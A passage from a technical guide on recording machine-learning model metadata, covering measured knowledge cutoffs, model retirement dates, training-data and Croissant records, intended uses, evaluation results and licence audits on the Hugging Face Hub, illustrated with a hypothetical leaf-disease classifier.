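| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
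| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

Stated cutoffs are often right to within a few months, but some are much too early and others much too late. The dates measured by Li and colleagues mark the first month in which a model's accuracy has reached its low level, so its useful knowledge ends earlier. Haiku 4.5 answered 37.0% of the questions for January 2025 correctly but only 27.2% of those for February, when guessing would give 25%. The model's measured date is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions, the middle 90% of the dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025.

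The two measured cutoffs for Llama 3.3 70B are about two years apart, most likely because one test covered exact prices and rates, while the other covered events that several newspapers had reported. A model's knowledge can stop being reliable at a much earlier date for one subject than for another, so a record should include a measured cutoff only with the name of the test.

Claude Sonnet 4 has two dates because its score fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that its developer added a smaller amount of newer data after the main training. Refusals could also explain part of the pattern, because developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if it has learned about them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third.

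A publisher who doesn't know the cutoff shouldn't ask the model. When Pęzik and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, it gave September 2021, nearly three years earlier than the cutoff its developer states. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but chose an answer with the words "I know this value" for only 38% of them.

Developers often don't state a date to check. Li and colleagues found a stated general knowledge cutoff for all five of the closed models they tested but for none of the five with public weights. For one model with public weights, a DeepSeek model, the developer had published dates for only part of the training data.

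### How performance changes with time

Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell between the first four and last four months of each model's test period, which normally covered the release month and the year before it. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points. To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers gave the same questions to four older models released before any of the events. Those models' accuracy fell by only 3.9 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by 10.1 points, much closer to the older models' 3.9.

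In a second experiment, the researchers asked models for the earnings per share of 50 large US companies, first from memory and then as a forecast from supplied documents. From memory, GPT-5.6 Sol was close enough in 87% of cases before its knowledge began to decline and in 31% afterwards. Its forecasts also got worse in the later period, but so did those of an older model and of simple formulas, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. An old model may therefore still be useful for work with supplied documents, although this experiment covered only four models and a few quarters.

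These figures can't show how quickly an image classifier loses accuracy, but the laboratory could find out by testing the leaf classifier on 200 photographs from 2021 that were held out of training and 200 from 2026. If accuracy were 94% on the first set and 81% on the second, it would have fallen 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 19. To check whether the new photographs are just harder to classify, the laboratory could ask plant pathologists to label both sets without seeing the dates. The result would be more useful to the seed company than any of the eight dates, and the record should include the date of the test.

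### How often developers maintain their models

Most models on the Hub change very little after their developers upload them. Castaño and colleagues examined more than 380,000 models in November 2023. The median model had three commits, and 71% had fewer than five. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, which suggests that many commits were part of the original upload.

The researchers then divided the models into two groups using six measures, including the number of commits, the time between commits and the share of closed discussions. They classed 62,818 models (16.4%) as high maintenance and 319,477 (83.6%) as low maintenance, though one sentence in the paper swaps the two percentages. High-maintenance models averaged 28.7 commits, compared with 3.0 for low-maintenance models.

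The 16.4% figure probably overestimates how many models receive real care. The method would have split any data into two groups, and some developers use software that makes a commit after every training step. One repository had 97,237 commits. The researchers warn that such automatic commits give "an illusion of high maintenance".

A lack of commits isn't a fault, because a finished model may need no changes. But users can't tell from the commit history whether the developer would fix a serious problem, so the developer can state how long it intends to keep fixing such problems, for instance until the project's funding ends.

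### When a model disappears

People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after the developer stops maintaining the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that a model that runs only on a company's servers stops working for everyone when the company shuts it down. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice.

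Research is hard to repeat once the model it used is retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. For 41.6% of the mentions, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. For 2.9%, the model was already retired when the paper was published. Among the mentions with a known retirement date, the average time from publication to retirement was 546 days.

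Companies usually announce a model's retirement before carrying it out. According to endoflife.date, a site that tracks the end of support for software, Anthropic calls a model deprecated once it has a retirement date and retired once requests to it fail. A single "end of life" field would confuse the two. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) has separate columns for the release, the announcement and the retirement. Where a company had announced no retirement, the paper's table records this with the date of the check, 22 July 2026. Including that date is good practice because the company could announce a retirement the next day.

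Copying these dates into the record is safer than linking to the company's page. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), Google's page doesn't give the announcement date and no longer lists models retired before November 2025, including the Gemini 1.5 family.

### Which dates to record and how to read them

Every record should have at least these dates:

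- the newest training data, separately for each dataset or training stage
- the last change to the weights
- for a model on a company's servers, the shutdown date, or "none announced" with the date of the check

A language model also needs its reliable knowledge cutoff if the developer has one. The other dates are useful as long as their names make clear what they describe. The laboratory's entries could be:

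```
dates:
  training_data_oldest: 2018-05
  training_data_newest: 2021-09
  weights_changed: 2026-03-16
  released: 2026-04-20
  repository_created: 2026-04-14
  description_changed: 2026-11-05
  support_ends: none announced
  support_checked: 2026-11-05
```

The date for the photographs has a month but no day, because the laboratory doesn't know the day. Writing `2021-09-01` would wrongly suggest that it does.

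For one version of a model, some of the dates have to come in a fixed order:

$$\text{newest training data} \le \text{end of training} \le \text{release}$$

Software can find mistakes by comparing a model's release date with its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues list 3 July 2024 as the release date of the language model Jamba Large 1.7, but one of the two cutoffs they found for it is 22 August 2024. A model's cutoff can't be later than its release, so at least one of these dates must be wrong.

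The relevant date in a record depends on what has to be recent. For facts or conditions in the world, it is the date of the newest training data on that subject. To see whether a model includes a correction, readers can compare the date of the correction with the dates of the model's weights and its base model's weights. The repository's dates are unsuitable for either purpose.

If the date of the newest data is missing, the end of training or the release date can serve as an upper limit. This works only if the weights are fixed, since a company can change a model on its servers without renaming it. An upper limit can show that a model is too old but not that it is recent enough. Without the date of the photographs, the seed company would know only that none was taken after March 2026, which is more than four years after the newest was taken.

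## Describing training data, intended use and publications

A data cutoff helps only if the user knows which data it applies to. Many publishers identify the data by name alone. The header of `camembert-base`, which Hugging Face uses as a teaching example, lists only `oscar` under `datasets`. OSCAR is a multilingual collection of web text with several releases. The entry doesn't show which release the developers used, although `language: fr` elsewhere in the header suggests that they used only the French part.

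### What to record about a dataset

Suppose the leaf photographs come from farms in the Netherlands and Belgium, and the collection contains 15,000 of them. The laboratory should record five things about it:

| Item | Leaf classifier | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `plant-lab/leaf-photographs` | Confusing two datasets with the same name |
| Version | 1.2.0 | Looking at labels that somebody corrected later |
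| Share used | 12,000 of 15,000 photographs | Overestimating what the model has seen |
| Filtering | Removed 1,800 blurred or disputed photographs | Expecting test results to hold in the field |
| Role | Fine-tuning | Taking test data for training data |

The laboratory used the other 1,200 photographs for checking, half of them to compare settings during training (validation) and half for the final test.

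A description of the filtering needs more detail than a word such as "cleaned". Here the laboratory removed photographs that were out of focus or on which two plant pathologists disagreed. Farmers will send blurred photographs too, and the disputed ones were probably the hardest, so a test on the remaining photographs will overstate the classifier's accuracy. The record also needs to explain how the laboratory divided the photographs between training and testing. If it had five pictures of each plant and split them at random, near-copies of the training pictures would end up in the test set. A note that it kept all of each farm's photographs in the same set would rule this out.

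When a model learns from several datasets, a dataset's "share" can mean how much of the dataset was used or how much of the training it made up. Suppose a language model is trained on 100 million passages, counting repeats, and 30 million of them come from an encyclopedia of 10 million passages. The developers used 100% of the encyclopedia, three times over, and it made up 30% of the training. Both figures are worth recording because repetition affects what a model learns best, as Cheng and colleagues found with the three copies of Wikipedia in the Pile.

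A dataset's usual roles are pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The leaf photographs were used for fine-tuning, and the encoder's pre-training data belong in the encoder's own record. The Hub's `datasets` field has no place to state a dataset's role. According to Hugging Face, the model's page lists the field's contents after the words "Datasets used to train:", so a laboratory that added its test set there would appear to have trained on it.

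### Linking to a Croissant record

FAIR4ML has separate properties for the roles a dataset can play, but none for the share of the dataset used or how it was filtered. However, Castro and colleagues define `trainedOn` as the dataset after preprocessing, so the laboratory can describe the filtered photographs as a separate dataset and link to that description.

Croissant is a suitable format for it. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains the format, and MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sets out version 1.1. A Croissant record is a JSON-LD file that describes a dataset and points to its files. Part of the record for the filtered photographs could be:

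```
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "@id": "https://example.org/leaf-photographs-filtered",
  "name": "leaf-photographs-filtered",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": {
    "@id": "https://example.org/leaf-photographs"
  },
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "prov:label": "Removed blurred and disputed photographs"
  }
}
```

The `prov:` terms come from PROV-O, a web standard for describing where things come from. The model record then needs only one line for the training data:

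```
ex:leaf-classifier
    fair4ml:trainedOn  <https://example.org/leaf-photographs-filtered> .
```

Software can follow the link to the filtered photographs, and from there to the original collection with its licence and creator. Croissant can also mark each photograph as training, validation or test data. If the laboratory finds a mistake in the description of the photographs, it corrects one record instead of the record of every model that used them.

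A Croissant record must have a name, description, licence, creator, web address, publication date and list of files. A version is recommended but not required. For versioned datasets, MLCommons also strongly recommends a SHA-256 hash for each file so that users can check their copy. However, the `sha256` values in the specification's opening example have 32 characters, while a SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64. A validator that checks the length would catch this error.

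A version number isn't enough to identify the contents of a dataset that keeps growing. Publishers who use Croissant can mark such a dataset as live, and MLCommons advises them not to change the version just because new data have arrived. Two models trained on version 1.0 of a live collection of share prices, one in 2024 and one in 2026, would therefore have different training data. Their records should include the date on which each developer downloaded the data, or the hashes of the files.

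When MLCommons (2026) announced Croissant 1.1 in February, it counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata and named Hugging Face among the sites that embed it. Software will often be able to find a dataset's Croissant record from its Hugging Face Hub identifier alone. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine learning conference NeurIPS has required Croissant's extra fields on responsible use for all dataset submissions in 2026.

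A record can still lack the most useful information, such as when the data were collected. Arda and colleagues used a language model to look for 30 Croissant fields in 602 papers about datasets. More than 90% of the papers described use cases and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the collection period. These figures are approximate because people checked the language model's output for only 102 of the papers. Someone who fills in a Croissant record from a paper will often have no dates to copy, and in those cases a user who follows the link to judge how current a model is will find none.

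### How often publishers name their data

Most models on the Hub have no training dataset listed in their metadata. In August 2025, Jewitt and colleagues found one listed for 136,890 of 1,922,385 models, or 7.1%. They mention an earlier study that put the share at about 14%.

Not all existing entries are usable. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 distinct dataset references from 152,246 models, comprising those with at least one "like" and their ancestors. They matched 10,193 references (81%) to a dataset on the Hub. Many references, like `oscar` in the example above, lacked the organisation's name. Some of the 2,321 unmatched references may point to datasets that their owners have deleted or never put on the Hub.

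About 26% of the models in this subset had a matched dataset, either in their own metadata or through an ancestor. So the models that people like are better documented than the Hub as a whole, though most still had no matched dataset.

The situation is somewhat better than the 7.1% figure suggests, because quantising a model uses no new training data and software can find the original data through the `base_model` field. For a fine-tuned model, that field leads to the parent's datasets but not to the data used for fine-tuning. For the leaf classifier, a program would find the encoder's training pictures but no pictures of diseased leaves.

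### Whether the dataset shows the intended use

In their description of FAIRnets, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the field for the training dataset also gives insight into a network's intended use.

If a record names the training dataset as "leaf photographs", a user can infer what the model's inputs look like and rule out some uses, such as finding rot in roots. If the user can also see the labels, they show which diseases the model can name. A classifier with 12 disease labels will still assign one of them to a leaf with a thirteenth disease, because it has no other outputs.

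People can use one dataset for many purposes. A developer could use the same crop photographs to train a model that recognises species or one that measures leaf area. A model's purpose is even harder to infer from a general collection such as COCO, a set of everyday photographs that the Croissant specification uses in several examples. COCO includes categories, boxes around objects and outlines of their shapes, so a developer can use it to train at least three kinds of model.

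The claim fails most clearly when someone wants to use the model somewhere new. Suppose an adviser in Kenya wants to use the leaf classifier to tell farmers when to spray. The varieties grown there may show different symptoms, which would lower the accuracy. The advice could also be bad if the accuracy stayed exactly the same. If $s$ is the share of diseased leaves that the classifier detects, $t$ the share of healthy leaves that it correctly passes, and $p$ the share of leaves that have the disease, the probability that a warning is right is

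$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)}$$

With $s = 0.90$ and $t = 0.95$, 89% of warnings are correct in a region where 30% of leaves have the disease, but only 27% are correct where 2% of leaves have it. Farmers in the second region who trusted the warnings would mostly spray healthy plants.

Nobody could work this out from the dataset's name. A good Croissant record would at least show that the photographs came from two countries in north-western Europe, which should make the adviser cautious. But it wouldn't show whether the laboratory had considered spraying decisions as a use and rejected it, so the laboratory has to state that separately.

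### Intended and excluded uses

On the Hub, the only structured field for intended use is `pipeline_tag`, which gives the task. The leaf classifier and a model that sorts X-rays have the same tag, `image-classification`. Hugging Face leaves intended uses and limitations to the text of the model card, where software has trouble finding them. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang looked at 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) and found information about usage under 97 different section names.

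FAIR4ML has an `intendedUse` property, whose value can be plain text, a web address or a defined term. A defined term is an entry in a published list, with its own address and meaning. Plain text is easier to write, but one laboratory may write "detecting plant disease" and another "crop health monitoring", and a search for either phrase will miss the other model. FAIR4ML has no property for excluded uses, so a publisher has to add one.

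In plain field names, the laboratory's entries could be:

```
task: image-classification
intended_use:
  - purpose: ex:disease-screening
    crops: [ex:tomato, ex:potato, ex:pepper]
    users: [ex:farm-adviser, ex:plant-pathologist]
    countries: [NL, BE]
excluded_use:
  - purpose: ex:spraying-decisions
    reason: The model does not estimate how severe a disease is.
countries_tested: [NL, BE]
```

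Each value is a single term, with the explanation next to it in prose. Countries have standard two-letter codes, and crops and diseases have identifiers in public collections such as Wikidata. It's best to keep exclusions out of the `intended_use` field, because a keyword search for Kenya would also find a classifier marked "not for use in Kenya".

Countries appear twice because `countries_tested` lists where the laboratory has tested the model, while `countries` under `intended_use` lists where the laboratory judges it suitable. The laboratory could reasonably add Luxembourg to the second list without testing there. The adviser in Kenya might accept a model intended for the whole world, then change her mind after seeing where its developers had tested it.

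Searching by excluded use is harder than it looks. This query asks for models that suit disease screening and don't exclude spraying decisions:

```
SELECT ?model
WHERE {
    ?model  ex:intendedUse  ex:disease-screening .
    FILTER NOT EXISTS {
        ?model  ex:excludedUse  ex:spraying-decisions .
    }
}
```

A search that filters out models by their excluded uses removes a leaf classifier whose publisher listed such a use, but keeps every model whose publisher left the field empty. The results therefore favor careless publishers over careful ones. A publisher with no uses to exclude should write "none known", and a search page should list models with an empty field separately.

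Croissant already uses defined terms for the conditions on a dataset, and recommends those in the Data Use Ontology, such as "General Research Use". These terms cover which uses are permitted, whereas `intended_use` covers which are suitable, and a legal use can still be a bad idea. Codes such as `duo:0000006` are also easy to get wrong. The Croissant specification introduces one example as a policy that allows general research, but the example contains that code, which stands for health and medical use. A reader is unlikely to notice the mistake, so publishers should choose terms from a menu that shows their names.

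A Croissant record can state permissions but can't enforce them, although MLCommons describes version 1.1 as an "active enforcer" of data rules. The specification leaves the interpretation of terms from outside vocabularies to whoever reads the file, and a program that ignores those terms can still download the data.

### Limitations and evaluation results

Limitations are usually prose as well. FAIR4ML's `modelRisks` property, for instance, accepts only text. A sentence such as "accuracy may be lower for some crops" is true of nearly every plant classifier, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. The laboratory can do better by dividing its test results by crop:

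| Crop | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 420 | 399 | 95% | 93% to 97% |
| Potato | 120 | 108 | 90% | 85% to 95% |
| Pepper | 60 | 45 | 75% | 64% to 86% |
| All | 600 | 552 | 92% | 90% to 94% |

The overall figure is high mainly because most of the photographs show tomatoes. A company that sells pepper seed should expect one wrong answer in four. If these numbers were in structured fields, the company could search for classifiers with at least 90% accuracy on peppers, and the leaf classifier wouldn't appear. Limitations that nobody has measured, such as how the classifier handles leaves with two diseases, still belong in prose.

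An evaluation result needs the dataset and its version, the metric, the value, the date and the exact version of the model. The Hub's header has long had a section for results, called `model-index`, but publishers use it loosely. In Hugging Face's own example for the language model Yi-34B, the metric field contains the name of the benchmark (a standard test) instead of a metric, so software can read the score, 64.59, but not what it measures.

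Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a newer format that is still under development. Each result goes into a small file in the model's repository:

```
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 0.412
```

The Hub shows the result on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. The publisher can add the dataset's revision, the date, a source and notes on the set-up. Three details need care:

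- The value has no unit. One of Hugging Face's examples gives a score as 20.90 and the other as 0.412, so a program might rank 41.2 and 0.412 far apart even if both mean 41.2%.
- If the publisher leaves out the date, the Hub uses the date of the commit. A test from 2024 that someone uploads today will look new.
- The dataset must be a registered benchmark, and Hugging Face has to approve it. The laboratory would need to register its leaf photographs or report those results elsewhere.

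Anyone can propose a result for somebody else's model, and the Hub marks it as coming from the community until the owner accepts it. A "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computers with a particular program. The badge is good evidence that the number is real, but not that the test resembles the user's task.

Such evidence is useful because, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), model cards, papers and evaluation sites report different scores for the same models. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which only 14% of repeated scores exactly matched the originals. They attribute the mismatches to missing details, such as prompt wording, and note that the tables in model cards have no link to the code or data behind them.

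They propose an extension of Croissant that ties each score to a dataset, a model, a metric and a computing environment. One of their examples records an accuracy of 25.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, which is barely better than guessing. The record identifies the model only as "OpenAI GPT API - Small", with no version, so nobody could repeat the test on the same model. The format allows a precise identifier, but the publisher has to supply it.

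Results also belong to a particular version of a model. The *Model* schema in aind-data-schema, a set of schemas for neuroscience data, lets developers add new training steps and evaluations for each version. If the laboratory retrains its classifier on more pepper leaves, it should keep the 75% result with version 1.0 and add a new result for version 2.0.

### Links to papers

A paper can supply what doesn't fit into fields, such as why the laboratory chose these 12 diseases and how the pathologists settled on the labels. It also shows who did the work, and experts may have reviewed it before publication.

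The link can mislead if it doesn't show how the paper relates to the model. When a model card links to a paper on arXiv, a site for research papers, the Hub turns the link into a tag that visitors can click to find other models with the same paper. If the laboratory's card credits the encoder's developers and links to their paper, the classifier will get the tag for a paper that doesn't mention leaves. FAIRnets has the same weakness, because its references come from the links in each README.

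Some schemas have separate fields for different kinds of citation. FAIR4ML has `referencePublication` for a paper related to the software and `citation` for any other work the publisher wants to cite. In Croissant, `citeAs` contains the citation to use for the dataset, while `citation` is for publications the dataset refers to.

Even a paper about the right model may describe another version. Suppose the laboratory wrote its paper about a prototype that recognised 10 diseases with 96% accuracy. It then added two diseases that are easily confused with the others, and version 1.0 reached only 92%. A seed company that took the figure from the paper would expect half as many mistakes as it will get. The laboratory can prevent this with two more fields:

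```
publications:
  - doi: leaf-paper
    relation: describes
    model_version: "0.9"
    differences: Version 0.9 recognised 10 diseases.
  - doi: encoder-paper
    relation: describes-base-model
```

Someone who downloaded the 2020 FAIRnets graph and read the 2019 paper would misjudge the graph's size and how the architecture data got into it.

Publishers can't rely on an outside service to maintain these links. Gesese and colleagues note that Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their software, has closed. Its successor, Hugging Face's Trending Papers, is mainly for finding new work and has little structured metadata.

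### The AI Transparency Atlas

In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues published the broadest recent check of these kinds of information. They read the documentation of five leading model families (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5), compared the 100 Hugging Face cards, and used software to score 50 models.

The 100 cards used 947 different section names. More than 90% of the cards covered the architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, often in passing. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's decisions.

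These percentages are probably too high for the Hub as a whole. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the Hub's models have no card. Mamirov and colleagues chose cards from a range of model types and sizes but don't say they chose them at random.

The software searched the web for documentation on the 50 models. Three language models then rated each topic as covered in detail, mentioned or absent, and the majority rating counted. The topic weights add up to 100 points, including 25 for safety evaluation, 20 for critical risks, 15 for training data and 10 for intended use. The whole exercise cost less than $3.

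| Topic | Points lost by all 50 models | Share of the available points |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | 148 | 74% |
| Hallucinations | 124 | 62% |
| Child safety | 116 | 58% |

Each of these topics is worth four points, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. These point values affect the ranking. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, is worth only two points, so the models could lose at most 100 points on it, even if developers neglected it just as badly. Interpretability, the weakest category in the 100 cards, isn't among the scored topics.

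The best providers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, reached about 80 points, and most others were below 60. The 50 models included image models, so low scores may come from irrelevant questions as well as poor documentation. The leaf classifier's record would lose points for not discussing deception or biological weapons, even if it were perfect for its purpose. The scores also depend on what the search found and on the judgement of language models, and the paper reports no comparison with human graders. It gives the number of topics as 23, although its list has 36.

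The Atlas is therefore more convincing about consistency than about which provider is best. If 100 cards use 97 names for one subject, software needs fixed fields. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers also publish their documentation as machine-readable JSON with 20 to 30 essential fields.

### Why developers withhold details of their data

Some developers deliberately leave the dataset field empty, often for competitive reasons. Mamirov and colleagues observe that detailed documentation can reveal a company's data sources and training methods to rivals, and that it takes staff time companies would rather spend on products.

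The argument for keeping training data secret from competitors is strong for some details and weak for others. A rival could save months of experiments if it knew the exact proportions of each source and the filtering rules. It would gain little from learning that a language model's training data included Wikipedia or ended in March 2026. Users get much of what they need from a general description, so a developer can publish the kinds of data, the period and the languages while keeping the proportions and filtering rules secret. The EU's required summary of training content reflects a similar compromise.

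The legal risk is more serious. A developer who lists a copyrighted collection gives the copyright owner evidence for a lawsuit. The law is unsettled, and Jewitt and colleagues compare two American decisions from 2025 on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. One court rejected the defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, and another accepted Meta's defence on the evidence before it.

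Jewitt and colleagues reply that documented permission is cheaper and more certain than a fair use defence, which the developer has to prove and which depends on the facts of each case. That should persuade a developer who has permission, but one who doesn't may well be safer saying nothing about the data. A company that builds a product on the model may still have to withdraw the product if the developer loses in court, and it can't judge that risk without knowing what the data were. A commercial user who finds the dataset field blank therefore has a reason to ask for a written guarantee.

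Keeping training data secret also makes a developer's own results less credible. Outsiders cannot rule out that the data included the test questions, so a high score might show only that the model memorized the answers.

Privacy is the best reason to withhold training data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't always make the data available to everyone, and hospital scans are an obvious case. But a record describes the data without containing them, and a Croissant file does the same, apart from small examples. A hospital can state that it used 40,000 chest scans from 2019 to 2023 without releasing any of them. It has to be more careful when describing small groups, since "three patients with a rare disease, treated in May 2022" could identify someone.

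The leaf photographs have a privacy problem of their own, because cameras often store the coordinates of each picture. A buyer could use them to find out which farms had diseased crops. The laboratory can remove the coordinates from the files, publish only the country and the season, and record the rest as withheld:

```
training_data:
  - identifier: plant-lab/leaf-photographs
    version: "1.2.0"
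    role: fine-tuning
    countries: [NL, BE]
    exact_locations: withheld
    reason: privacy of the farmers
```

An adviser in another climate learns from this that the photographs were taken in unfamiliar conditions, and a researcher who needs to know more about the soil or weather can ask.

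## Stating the licence so that others can rely on it

By default, a copyright owner keeps all rights. Anyone can download an unlicensed model from the Hugging Face Hub, but downloading it doesn't give them permission to change it or pass it on. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 2.9 million models on the Hub and finds no licence on almost 70% of them. Of the rest, more than two thirds have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open source.

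A catalogue shouldn't guess a missing licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to predict missing licences from a model's tags and the names of its technical settings. These predictions can help researchers study the Hub as a whole, but even a correct one doesn't give anyone permission to use a model.

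### What a licence entry should contain

A licence entry needs an identifier, the object it covers, a link to the full text and the copyright notice.

The identifier should be the exact one from the SPDX list, such as `Apache-2.0`, because a small change to a licence can matter. For example, Moonshot released its language model Kimi K2 under a "modified MIT" licence, which requires attribution from large businesses, such as those with a product that has more than 100 million monthly users (Willison, 2026). Labelling such a model `MIT` would hide that condition. For a custom licence, SPDX allows identifiers that begin with `LicenseRef-`, and the Hub's header has the value `other`.

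It matters which object a licence applies to, because one model name can cover several licences. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of language models, lists the terms of every model it used. The code of Google's Gemma 2 is under Apache-2.0, but the weights have separate terms that prohibit certain uses. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 are under Apache-2.0, while the 3B size is for non-commercial use only. Terms also change between releases. Gemma 4 is under Apache-2.0, according to *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026).

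Users need the full text of a licence because a label can't show unusual clauses. For example, OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for "Model Materials" that the OSI was reviewing in August 2026, ends the rights of anyone who sues over a copyright or patent that the materials allegedly infringe, unless the other side sued first. In *For Approval*, Landley (2026) asked what happens under this clause if the person suing has a valid claim. A photographer who found her pictures in a model's training data would want to know about the clause. The publisher should keep the text in the repository, since a linked web page can change.

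The copyright notice names the owner, usually with a year. For the leaf classifier, the entries could be:

```
licences:
  - covers: weights
    identifier: LicenseRef-leaf-research-only AND Apache-2.0
    texts: [LICENSE, LICENSE-ENCODER]
    notices:
      - Copyright 2026 Example University
      - Copyright 2023 Encoder Lab
  - covers: code
    identifier: Apache-2.0
    texts: [LICENSE-CODE]
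    notices: [Copyright 2026 Example University]
  - covers: training photographs
    identifier: CC-BY-NC-4.0
    texts: [LICENSE-PHOTOGRAPHS]
    notices: [Copyright 2018-2021 the photographers]
```

`AND` is SPDX notation for a work to which both licences apply. The weights need it because they still contain the encoder developers' work. A user has to comply with both licences, so a search for models that allow commercial use should exclude the classifier.

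### Types of licence

Most licences belong to one of four types:

- A permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD-3-Clause or Apache-2.0, allows any use, including commercial use, if people who pass on the work keep the licence text and notices.
- A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, requires people who distribute a modified version to do so under the same or compatible terms.
- A non-commercial licence, such as CC BY-NC 4.0, allows copying and changes only for purposes that aren't commercial.
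- A use-restricted licence, such as OpenRAIL or Meta's Llama licences, prohibits certain uses and usually requires publishers of derived models to pass the prohibitions on.

Creative Commons also has ShareAlike licences, which work like copyleft for texts and pictures.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the OSI's definition forbids discrimination against fields of use. An MIT or Apache licence therefore can't prohibit military or medical uses. If the laboratory released its classifier under MIT, the entry excluding spraying decisions would be advice with no legal force.

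### An audit of permissive labels

In February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues published an audit of whether permissively labelled models come with the documents those licences require. They call a label without the documents "permissive washing". They looked at chains, each of which leads from a dataset through a model to an application that uses the model, and built them in four steps:

1. They took the Hub's 1.92 million models, kept those with at least one "like" and added their ancestors.
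2. They kept the 39,942 models for which they could identify a training dataset, either the model's own or an ancestor's.
3. They searched GitHub for each model's full name and found matches in 721,799 Python files. To discard mere mentions, they parsed each file and checked it against 8,968 known ways of loading a model. This left 167,959 applications.
4. They removed applications that no GitHub user had starred, and then everything that wasn't part of a complete chain.

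The result was 124,278 chains, made up of 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. There are more chains than applications because a model with two datasets and ten applications forms 20 chains.

For the audit, the researchers chose the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. They downloaded each README and any file with a name such as LICENSE or NOTICE, then searched these files with ScanCode, a program that recognises more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. They counted a licence text as present if at least 90% of it matched, and a notice as present if it identified a copyright holder.

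| | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the models did not include the text of the licence named on their label. Popular models did little better. The text encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 3,737 likes, had no licence text, and BERT, one of the best-known language models, had the text but did not name a copyright holder. Of the 462 models and datasets published by fifteen prominent organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

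The researchers think the two sites' designs explain much of the difference. GitHub users expect a LICENSE file, whereas on the Hub the licence is a line in the header. The researchers' search could have missed licence texts in unusual places, but probably not many. In 97.8% of the 364 model repositories checked, it found at least one of the licences that a full scan would find.

They next checked whether copyright notices survive when people build on a model. They followed 2,104 links to applications from the few models that had both documents. In 121 of these links (5.75%), the application contained the model's notice. The paper's summary describes this as a share of applications, but it is a share of links, and one application can use several models. For datasets with both documents, the model contained the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 links (27.59%).

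Applications outside the 5.75% did not necessarily break a licence. An application that loads a model by its Hub name usually downloads the weights when it runs, so its GitHub repository doesn't contain a copy of the model. The MIT licence requires the notice in copies of the work, so a developer who distributes no copy may not need to include it. A company that sells a phone app with the weights inside must include the notice. The researchers also looked for the notice's exact wording, so they would have missed a paraphrase.

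### Whether a missing text cancels the permission

Jewitt and colleagues argue that a label alone leaves the permission unclear, because the permission and its conditions are in the licence text. Someone who passes on the model without the text and notice may be acting outside the licence, in which case ordinary copyright applies and the owner can sue. The researchers cite court decisions enforcing such conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US court treated the terms of an open-source licence as conditions enforceable under copyright law. In 2024, a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching a copyleft licence.

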